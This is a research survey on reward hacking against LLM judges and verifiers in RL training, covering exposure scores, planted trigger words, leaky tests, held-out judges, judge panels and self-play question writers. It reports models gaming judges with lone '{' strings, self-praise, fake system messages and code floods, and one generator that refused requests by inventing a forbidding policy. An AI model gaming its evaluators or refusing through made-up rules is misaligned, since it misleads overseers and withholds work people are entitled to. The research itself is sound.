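The experiments consisted of 36 GRPO runs with seven judges, on hard or easy problems. The judge, which always had the reference answer, supplied the only reward. A programmatic checker provided the hidden ground truth. A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong responses of that kind that the judge accepted rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for a second evaluation.

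The model exploited the verifier in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, which is a pattern's false positive rate (FPR) multiplied by its frequency at the start of the run. That pattern had the highest FPR in 6 of the 12 runs and the highest starting frequency in only 2. In 5 runs it had neither.

Exploits made up a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the earlier runs, which could make those models unusual. Lyu and colleagues addressed this with six more runs, each seeded with only two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that exposure ranked the two patterns differently from either FPR or frequency, and they recorded their predictions before training. One version of each pair is below.

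| Pair | Pattern | Share of responses | FPR | Exposure | First exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes, step 60 |
| A | "Correct", plus a promise of a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes, step 40 |
| B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| C | "Correct", plus a promise of a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes, step 60 |
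| C | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

The judge's FPR alone identifies the wrong pattern in pairs A and B, as does frequency alone in pair C. Exposure identified the right pattern in all six runs, and each exploit took hold within the range of steps that Lyu and colleagues predicted.

Exposure also explains Huang and colleagues' odd result. Lyu and colleagues trained against both versions of that judge, starting from the same models. The fine-tuned version accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on only 13%, a much wider gap than in the averages for symbol-only responses. GRPO reinforces the exact strings a model writes, so an average over similar strings can be misleading. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. It exploited the original in only one, which was also the only run where the original's highest exposure passed 1.92.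 No pattern with exposure below 1.92 took hold in any of the main runs.

FPR is still worth measuring. Lyu and colleagues tested how well each score separates patterns that a model exploits from those it doesn't by calculating the chance that a random exploited pattern outranks a random unexploited one. In the 24 runs with their four main judges, that chance was 97% for exposure and 94% for FPR alone. Exposure's main advantage over FPR is in predicting the order in which the model finds flaws. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers scored 38%, which is worse than chance.

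The prediction covers only the first exploit. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300, and in each case the judge accepted the replacement more often. Early in a run, most responses are honest attempts and many fail, so several patterns can beat the group average, and exposure determines which is rewarded first. Once the first exploit fills most of each group, honest failures no longer pull the average down, and another pattern can gain only if the judge accepts it more often. A run can therefore move from a common exploit to a more reliable one, provided the model still occasionally writes the second.

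### Why hard problems matter

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, although some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 on those problems. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, the model exploited the judge on the hard set but not on the easy one.

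The reason lies in GRPO's comparison within a group. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses to a problem, each accepted response gets an advantage of

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

Suppose a model writes "{" and the judge accepts it. On a hard problem, the other seven responses may all be honest attempts that fail, so q is 1/8 and the exploit gets an advantage of 2.47. On an easy problem, five of the others may be correct, so q is 6/8 and the exploit gets 0.54. The reward is the same in both cases, but the advantage is larger on the hard problem because fewer other responses earn that reward. In the actual runs, an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

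The judge also rejects the exploit some of the time, so on average the model gains from writing a pattern only if its FPR is higher than the share of all responses that the judge accepts. The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of early responses on hard problems and about 65% on easy ones. A string with an FPR of 61% therefore does far better than the average response on a hard problem and slightly worse on an easy one. When Lyu and colleagues added this comparison to their score, the score separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did, mainly because it rated patterns on easy problems lower.

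The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap, but GRPO's arithmetic makes difficulty the most likely cause.

### Planted triggers

Lyu and colleagues planted exploits in the generator and used judges with natural flaws. Egashira and colleagues instead planted a systematic error in the grader and no exploits in the generator. They set decimal addition and subtraction problems and graded the answers with a checker that was perfect except that it also accepted any response containing a chosen trigger word.

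A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained with the perfect checker went from 16% to 94% correct on new problems. It reached 54% when the trigger was "Certainly" and ended at 2% when the trigger was "python". A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did far less harm, and the model still reached 87%.

The two words led to different outcomes because they go with different ways of answering. A model that starts with "Certainly!" can still do the sum properly, and mostly did. But once nearly every response contains the word, every response in a group earns the same reward, so GRPO has no differences to learn from and progress stops. A model that writes "python" tends to write a program as well. It had no way to run one, so it made up the output, and training reinforced this method even though it rarely gives the right answer. For example, when asked for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756,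 which is 79.637, it produced plausible code and an answer of −33.054.

To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word trigger. They first measured how often the untrained model used each trigger and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. Models collapsed when their trigger was common and tended to appear in worse responses. The model trained with "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions and got 2% right. "To the result" was about as common but tended to appear in better responses, and that model's accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Let me verify" tended to appear in worse responses but was rarer at the start, and that model reached 89% without picking up the phrase.

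Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" test with an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote the trigger word during training. The model learned as if the checker had been perfect. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, the flaw had an exposure of zero, although the checker would have accepted every response containing the trigger.

Real verifier flaws rarely work every time, so Egashira and colleagues also tested less reliable triggers. When "python" earned the false reward 80% of the time, learning slowed greatly but did not fully collapse. One model started to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the exploit disappeared, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. The difference between a pattern's FPR and the average acceptance rate may explain this. Using a trigger that works half the time raises the reward of a model that gets a fifth of its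 sums right, but lowers it once the model gets more than half right. On problems where the model never reaches that accuracy, a 50% trigger could continue to raise its reward.

Training a 32-billion-parameter model produced the same split between delay, plateau and collapse, so the pattern isn't limited to very small models. But the task was still simple arithmetic, and the trigger rules were clear-cut, unlike the mix of cues that an LLM judge responds to.

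### Weak tests that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined flaws that nobody had planted, and its results look much more reassuring. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks under two conditions that differed only in the tests used for reward. In one set of runs, the model earned reward by passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. In the other, it had to pass about a hundred extra tests per task instead. The author had preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and the threshold for a meaningful difference before the data existed.

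After 400 steps, training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher in the runs with weak tests. On tasks that neither set of runs had trained on, graded by the extra tests, those runs scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The whole interval was below the preregistered limit of 1.5 points for a harmful difference. Both sets of runs improved on the starting model.

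The extra reward came from real false positives, but training does not seem to have taught the model to produce them. Their share of the rewarded programs rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program on the same tasks, and samples from it predicted fairly well which tasks would give false rewards during training (rank correlation 0.80). On the task where false rewards persisted most, all 55 buggy programs were different, whereas a model that had found a trick would probably have repeated it.

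Huang and colleagues' run showed no sign of trouble until about step 450, so 400 steps may have been too few. A preregistered follow-up ran two other model families for 800 steps and again found no growth in false positives. This was good evidence for one family, but the test of the other was weak and would have missed a rise of about four percentage points more than half the time.

These results conflict with the collapses less than they seem to. Rewards overstated real ability in both. The difference is whether cheating got more reward than trying to solve the problem. A lone "{" takes no work, and a weak judge accepts it on problem after problem, including ones the model can't solve. A buggy program that passes three tests is usually an honest attempt with a small mistake, and the same bug won't help on the next task. A correct program for the same task gets the same reward, so when a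 group contains both, GRPO gives them equal advantages and training doesn't favor the bug.

That protection disappears when all the accepted programs in a group are wrong. This happened in about 12% of the groups in which at least one program passed the weak tests, and GRPO then reinforced only wrong programs. With longer tasks or larger models, this might teach the model to write such programs regularly, but the study tested neither. It did find a hint of local harm on unseen tasks with leaky tests, where the weakly tested runs were 1.6 points behind, but in a second model family the difference went the other way.

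### Two cases from development

Researchers have also found such exploits by accident. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built at Meta in which an AI agent operates a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. People wrote the tasks and the correct solutions. A verifier grades the agent by comparing each action that changes something with the corresponding action in the solution. It uses exact matching for details such as which email the agent replied to, and an LLM judge for free text.

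When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as a reward for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks. The only graded action in these tasks is the final message to the user, so the reward depends almost entirely on the LLM judge. The agent filled the message with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers. In one example, the user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events, and the message contained template code instead of a name. Froger and colleagues added a check on the message's style, the same for all tasks, and the exploit did not return in follow-up experiments. They do not report how often the exploit worked before or after they added the check.

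*AdvancedIF* (2025), a benchmark for following complex instructions, describes a plainer form of persuasion. The developers were training a model with an LLM judge that checked each response against a written list of requirements. The model began adding assurances that it had followed all the instructions, and the judge gave it credit for them. The developers then added a requirement to every list that the response contain no such remarks.

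Each of these fixes blocks one exploit after someone has noticed it. Lyu and colleagues tested this kind of patch by repeating four of their runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest FPR, which a developer would probably fix first after probing the judge. The model had exploited a different pattern in the original runs, and it exploited that one again. In the other two runs they blocked the pattern that the model had exploited. This delayed exploitation by 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, but the model switched to another pattern. The style check in Gaia2 may have held up better because it covers a whole class of odd outputs rather than one string.

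### From answers to questions

All of these experiments trained models that write answers, and in most of them the judge or checker had a trusted answer to compare with, which a judge of new benchmark items lacks. The crudest exploits should matter less for questions, however, because a fixed program like the one that discards malformed drafts in VHG would remove a lone "{" before it reached the judge. Self-praise could survive that step, because a worked solution could include a sentence claiming that every condition has been checked.

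Seeded experiments help explain what causes exploitation, but they don't measure how often it happens. Lyu and colleagues show that training amplifies a pattern if the model writes it often enough and the judge accepts it often enough, but they had to create those conditions themselves. Zhao and colleagues, Huang and colleagues and the Gaia2 team all saw exploits arise without seeding, but we can't tell from three reported failures how many runs went well.

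Question generators may not need any seeding. An answer generator almost never writes "{" by itself, but invalid items are common. In YourBench, human annotators judged about 15% of the questions invalid even after filtering. Take the judge from the theory section that accepts 90% of items with a dropped condition, and suppose that 5% of a generator's drafts have that fault. At 256 drafts per step, the exposure is

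256 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 11.5,

six times the lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues saw a pattern take hold. Their threshold belongs to one small model, one type of problem and 300 steps, so it may be quite different for question writing. The calculation only suggests that the scarcity of natural exploits, which protected their unseeded model, might not protect a question generator.

A reward for difficulty probably adds to the risk. Exploits became more common on hard problems because honest attempts earned little there. With VHG's reward, a question generator similarly earns little for valid items that the solver finds easy. The leaky tests did little harm partly because a correct program earned as much as a buggy one, but here a valid, easy item earns less than a flawed one that passes as valid and hard.

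A larger generator makes fewer careless mistakes, so natural faults are rarer, but it may also produce subtler faults outside the 14 kinds that Lyu and colleagues tracked. The outcome also depends a lot on whether the faults are one-off mistakes, like the 55 different buggy programs, or a habit that works on almost any question, like dropping a condition.

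## Training experiments: plausible errors, held-out judges and ensembles

A fluent solution with one wrong sum is harder to catch than an output containing only "{", because finding the error requires redoing the arithmetic. A held-out verifier can help, but only if it doesn't share the training judge's mistakes. Several groups have tested this safeguard on answer generators.

### Errors that became more convincing

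Zhou ran the most direct test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems, then judged them itself without a reference answer. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair. An exact-match check on 1,319 separate problems supplied the hidden ground truth.

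Zhou made the model answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning switched off, so that there would be plenty of wrong answers for the judge to accept. This kept the model's accuracy near 20%, although it solves 93% of these problems without those restrictions.

Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy barely changed, from 20.9% to 20.2%, so the judge was accepting far more wrong answers. The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but they contained arithmetic mistakes. Larger models did no better. With an 8-billion-parameter model as both generator and judge, the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers the judge accepted) rose from 44% to 93%.

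In a control experiment, Zhou kept the same data and training method (DPO) but rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdict rather than from DPO itself.

The effect was much smaller where the generator made fewer mistakes, as Zhou's bound on the gap requires. With reasoning switched on, the pass rate exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as generator and judge, three of five runs showed the same inflation and two showed none. A builder can therefore infer little about the next run from one that shows no inflation.

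### Second opinions from other model families

Zhou then gave the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to judges not used in its training. The table shows one of the three runs. The last column is calculated from Zhou's error rates and average accuracies.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | All answers passed, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% → 91% | 72% → 92% |
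| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 66% → 85% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 65% → 80% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 81% → 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 54% → 58% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, unanimous | 44% → 55% | 50% → 57% |
| Exact match with the true answer | | 21% → 20% |

Every judge's pass rate rose, including Gemma's, although the generator had no contact with Gemma during training. A developer using Gemma to check progress would have seen the share of "correct" answers rise from 81% to 93%, which looks like confirmation of progress. The generator had learned to write answers that look right, and this was enough to pass other judges that also relied on appearance.

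Llama was the most resistant judge, but not because it was good at finding the errors. Its true positive rate (TPR) fell from 75% to 65%, so it also rejected more correct answers. Youden's index (J) fell from 0.27 to 0.08, which left Llama hardly better than the other judges at telling right answers from wrong ones.

After training, the unanimous panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training. Shared errors are only part of the reason. Each judge accepted so many wrong answers by then that a panel with independent errors would still have accepted 47%, compared with 24% before training.

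When the panel supplied the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy again stayed flat. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a fourth judge that was not part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. This rise was larger than when a single judge supplied the reward, although Zhou measured it on a smaller sample of 128 problems. Having to satisfy three judges may have pushed the generator towards errors that convince judges in general, rather than errors that exploit the quirks of one model.

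Combining several scorers is an older idea than LLM judges. Two 2023 papers, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* by Coste and colleagues and *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein and colleagues, studied ensembles of reward models. Zhou summarizes this earlier work as showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. In Zhou's own experiments, the reduction was small before training and even smaller afterwards.

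### Selection without training

This can happen without training the generator. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of coding tasks, and then judge them. Hidden unit tests showed which programs were correct. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true rate. When Zhou kept the program the judge rated highest out of 16, the gap grew to 59 points. Selection mostly raised the judge's pass rate, while the share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

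An 8-billion-parameter judge choosing among the same programs still overstated the result by 38 points. For some models, prompt wording mattered even more than size. Llama-3.1-8B understated the pass rate by 11 points under a strict prompt and overstated it by 72 points under a lenient one, with the programs unchanged.

A panel did better here than on GSM8K. Three judges from two model families unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, while the strictest judge alone accepted 26%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted only 7%. These programs were written before any selection or training, and nobody has shown that the panel would keep this advantage against a generator trained to produce programs the panel accepts.

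### Making the judge answer first

The repair that worked was making the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. On the 128-problem sample, a judge told to recompute the solution and reject when unsure still accepted 71.9% of the trained generator's wrong answers. The same model accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first, even though it could see the proposed answer. Its own answer was right 97% of the time. A Llama judge also improved, with its false-positive rate falling to 3.5%.

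Hiding the proposed answer from the judge altogether gave almost the same result on the full test set. The judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. Zhou also used this blind judge as the training reward. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the inflation, but the generator's mathematical accuracy stayed about the same.

Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge's independence from the proposed answer, but longer reasoning may explain some of it. In the Gemma runs, the blind judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256. A fair test would give both the same token budget and would help builders decide what to pay for.

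The method also depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. On the coding tasks, committing first reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 38 points to 23, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better. It increased the overstatement from 59 points to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found the same split in an independent test. An automated search produced programs for merging overlapping intervals, and an ordinary judge accepted 90 of 96 in one run and 93 of 96 in another. Every program it accepted passed the tests visible to the search but failed a hidden set. A judge that committed to its own answer first accepted none. On another task, that answer was wrong, and in one run the search converged on exactly the score the judge had committed to, exploiting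 the judge's error instead of its reliance on the candidate.

A builder can test for this in advance by having the judge solve a sample of tasks and scoring its answers against checks hidden from it. The model that does best may not be the expected one. In the same study, a smaller judge solved a task that a frontier judge failed, and of the two, only the smaller one resisted the gaming on that task.

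The limits from the theory section also apply to benchmark items. Answers must be short enough to match exactly, and the judge rejects valid questions that are too hard for it.

### A held-out panel that exposed the problem

Results for held-out judges are more encouraging in a study of longer, open-ended answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as facts that a good answer should mention. A training verifier decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was the share of the total weight those criteria carried.

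The experiments compared two training verifiers. The weaker, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of each. The panel's judgments never influenced the reward.

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong one, the two scores stayed close together. To see what the generator was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at criteria that the training verifier credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. They defined

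exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

Suppose the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight. If all three panel judges reject four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. A criterion that only two judges reject doesn't count, so split decisions favour the generator. The rate also covers only recent gains. At 60%, most of the latest gains would be false, but the total reward could still be mostly valid.

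| Training verifier | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Results on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, supported the panel's findings. The HealthBench score of the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of training.

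The verifiers' most common mistake, at 33% of cases, was crediting both parts of a two-part criterion when the answer supplied only one. In another 21%, they credited an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. A judge that misses half of a two-part criterion would probably also miss a condition that a worked solution omits without saying so, although the study didn't test this.

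### Why the panel succeeded there

The judges' skill is probably the biggest difference between the two studies. Zhou's outside judges accepted between 48% and 76% of wrong answers before training began, so they had little ability to lose. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a cheap model with three of the best then available. Their task was also easier to check, because a judge can tell whether an answer mentions a side effect by reading it, but has to do the arithmetic to find a wrong total in a word problem. The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each of these differences contributed.

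The two studies also differ in what counts as success. Zhou knew the right answers and could see every error the judges missed. Mahmoud and colleagues had no hidden ground truth, so they could count the errors the panel found but not those that both the panel and the training verifier missed. They say they can't rule out such errors.

In the same paper, the panel also missed a fault in the rubric itself. When the three panel models had the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained on the strong verifier to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so the training verifier could apply the rubric perfectly and still reward worse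 answers.

A held-out judge that uses the training judge's instructions will share their omissions. If the checklist for benchmark items doesn't include a check that the solution uses every condition in the question, a second model with the same checklist may not look for that either. Changing the held-out judge's instructions may be as useful as changing the model.

A held-out judge can also lose its independence through training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the open model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold" judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, used these judges to reward answer generators, and had the gold judge evaluate the results. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the training reward rose to the maximum while the gold score eventually fell, which exposed the exploitation.

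The outcome changed when the small judges learned to copy the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Scores from the small judges and the gold judge then rose together. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these generators and found the same trick each time. The generator refused the request, invented a policy forbidding it, and added an assessment praising the refusal. The gold judge gave these outputs high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

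Small reasoning judges trained without copying the gold judge's reasoning did not have this effect, and the gold judge again detected the exploitation. The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers almost equally well either way (85.9 and 85.1 out of 100), so this agreement did not reveal the blind spot that the judge trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning shared with it.

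A common origin can't be the whole explanation, because the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in training either judge. On the creative-writing section of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the 8-billion-parameter generator scored 89.6%, higher than Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues' other two base models scored much lower there, so the trick doesn't seem to transfer equally well from every generator.

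### How much a stronger judge helps

If a held-out judge needs skill, one could instead use the stronger model in the training loop. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested how much this helps. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with GRPO, using eight judges that saw no reference answers. Wang set each judge's threshold at the start so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter generator. AUC, measured before training, is the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

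| Judge | AUC | FPR before training | FPR in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |

Gupta and Joshi suspected that error rates from fixed outputs understate what happens in training, and here they understated it severely. The best judge's false positive rate tripled, and most of the others came to accept nearly every wrong answer. In a typical example, the generator correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer.

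Within each family, the larger judge was exploited less. Size was a poor guide across families, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did worse than the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and much worse than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. AUC was a better guide, with higher values going with less exploitation across all 12 pairings of generator and judge (rank correlation −0.69). Wang's result applies only to off-the-shelf judges, and the fine-tuned judge that Lyu and colleagues tested did not follow this pattern.

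Wang also asked whether the time it takes to fool a judge depends on the judge's own skill or on its lead over the generator. If it depends on the lead, a judge that is further ahead should take longer to fool. But in two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, by a factor of 3.5 in the clearer comparison. The experiment's 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one pairing had a judge smaller than the generator, and that judge could solve the problems about as well as the generator could, so the experiment did not test a truly weaker judge.

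The generator may matter too, because better models seem to make mistakes that are harder to see. Gupta and Joshi cite a study, outside reinforcement learning, in which the false positive rate of a judge without references rose from 32% to 83% as the generators it assessed became stronger.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdict serves as the reward, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. The generator soon learned to exploit the judge, and reward kept rising while accuracy fell. This happened faster with an even weaker judge.

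To fix this, they added a critic instead of another vote. The critic reads the solution and argues that it is wrong before the judge decides, and it receives whatever reward the generator doesn't. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments.

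Wrong answers that fool a stronger training judge are rarer, but they also seem more likely to fool a second judge. Wang gave Llama-3.2-3B wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama more than ordinary wrong answers did, while those that had fooled the two larger ones partly transferred to Llama. Generators may exploit a weak judge's own quirks, producing errors that another model can spot.

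### How many opinions a panel holds

The figure of nine judges and two votes that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli asked nine leading models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators served as the right answer. The effective number of votes comes from a formula used in survey sampling,

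n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0 all the votes count in full, and with φ = 1 they amount to one. Kohli measured φ = 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy. Ambiguity in the items explains little of this gap. Human annotators often disagreed, but even on items where at least 80% of them agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

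Models from different suppliers still made correlated errors. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same with newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes provided only as much information as 1.4 independent votes.

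Small open models made different mistakes from frontier judges, with an average correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups' errors. Adding five open models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes, which measures the judges' independence, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority verdict was less accurate than that of the three frontier judges alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%), because the open models were wrong much more often.

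Whether a panel beats its best member also varies. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the full panel. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed each one. A builder with trusted labels for a few hundred items can directly measure whether a panel beats its best judge.

All three studies used fixed items that nobody had optimised to win the judges' approval. A generator trained against one judge may learn errors that other judges share, as Zhou's did, and an n_eff measured before training wouldn't show this. Some voting methods give less weight to judges whose errors overlap, but Gupta and Joshi found no tests of these methods in reinforcement learning.

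### What a held-out verifier can certify

When two verifiers give opposite verdicts on the same item, one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of items on which they disagree. Disagreement is therefore useful evidence of error even without ground truth. In the run from Zhou's experiment shown above, the training judge passed 92% of answers after training and Llama passed 58%. They must have disagreed on at least a third of the answers, which was a strong reason to doubt at least one of the judges.

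However, the minimum can be far too low. The training judge was wrong on 73% of the answers and Llama on 52%. Gemma was also wrong on nearly three quarters of them, but its pass rate was within about a point of the training judge's, so comparing their pass rates would not have revealed the problem. Two judges can agree because both are accurate or because both make the same errors.

Trends can help if the builder records both judges' verdicts before training begins. In the same run, the training judge's pass rate rose by 20 points and Llama's by about 5, which suggests that much of the apparent progress was specific to the training judge. The comparison can't show whether the 5-point rise reflected real progress, and in this run it did not.

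A held-out verifier also stops being an independent check once a builder filters with it. Suppose the first judge lets 100 invalid items through and the second rejects 60 of them. Removing those 60 is worthwhile, but both judges accept the 40 that remain. If the builder then audits the finished benchmark with the second judge, and that judge's verdicts are consistent, it will accept every item, including the 40 invalid ones.

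## Training experiments with models that write the questions

In self-play, one model writes questions, another tries to solve them, and both train on the results. In the simplest version, as Lai and colleagues describe it, the question generator's reward rises with the solver's failure rate. This rewards broken questions as well as hard ones. For example, a question with missing information gets the maximum reward because no solver can answer it.

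Researchers mostly use self-play to improve the solver, not to build benchmarks, but the question generator has much the same role in both. Several teams examined how its questions changed during training. These experiments are more relevant to benchmark generation than the results for answer generators, although few of them include a learned verifier of items in the reward.

### When a majority vote supplies the key

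Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of the same base model and no questions at all. One copy writes a mathematics question and the other answers it ten times. The most common answer becomes the key. If p is the share of answers that match the key, the question earns

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|,

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. A question on which all ten answers agree earns nothing, and one on which exactly five agree earns 1. Complete confusion pays badly. If all ten answers differ, p is 0.1 and the reward is only 0.2.

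After this training, the generator writes 8,000 new questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the key. The solver trains on these, and the cycle repeats. Huang and colleagues point out that the filter also serves as quality control, because low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or ill-posed.

An ambiguous question doesn't always scatter the answers, though. "How many divisors does 36 have?" has the answer 9 if only positive divisors count and 18 if negative ones count too. If the attempts split evenly between these answers, p is 0.5, so the question earns the full reward and passes the filter. R-Zero's reward therefore fails to penalize some ambiguous questions, even without an LLM judge.

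R-Zero checked its answer keys against GPT-4o's answers to 200 questions per iteration, and again against Gemini's answers to a sample of 500. Both checks in the table used a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Iteration | Keys that match GPT-4o | Keys that match Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | not reported | 42% |

Accuracy falls steadily in both columns, but they differ by 14 points at the third iteration, so the exact level is uncertain. A mismatch can mean a wrong key, an ambiguous question or a mistake by the reference model, which probably makes more mistakes as questions get harder. When a single model played both roles, key accuracy was lower, falling from 63% to 33% over three iterations.

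Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to harder questions. Their evidence is that one fixed solver matched GPT-4o on 59% of the first iteration's questions but only 47% of the third's. More ambiguous questions would also produce that drop, because the solver and GPT-4o would more often interpret them differently.

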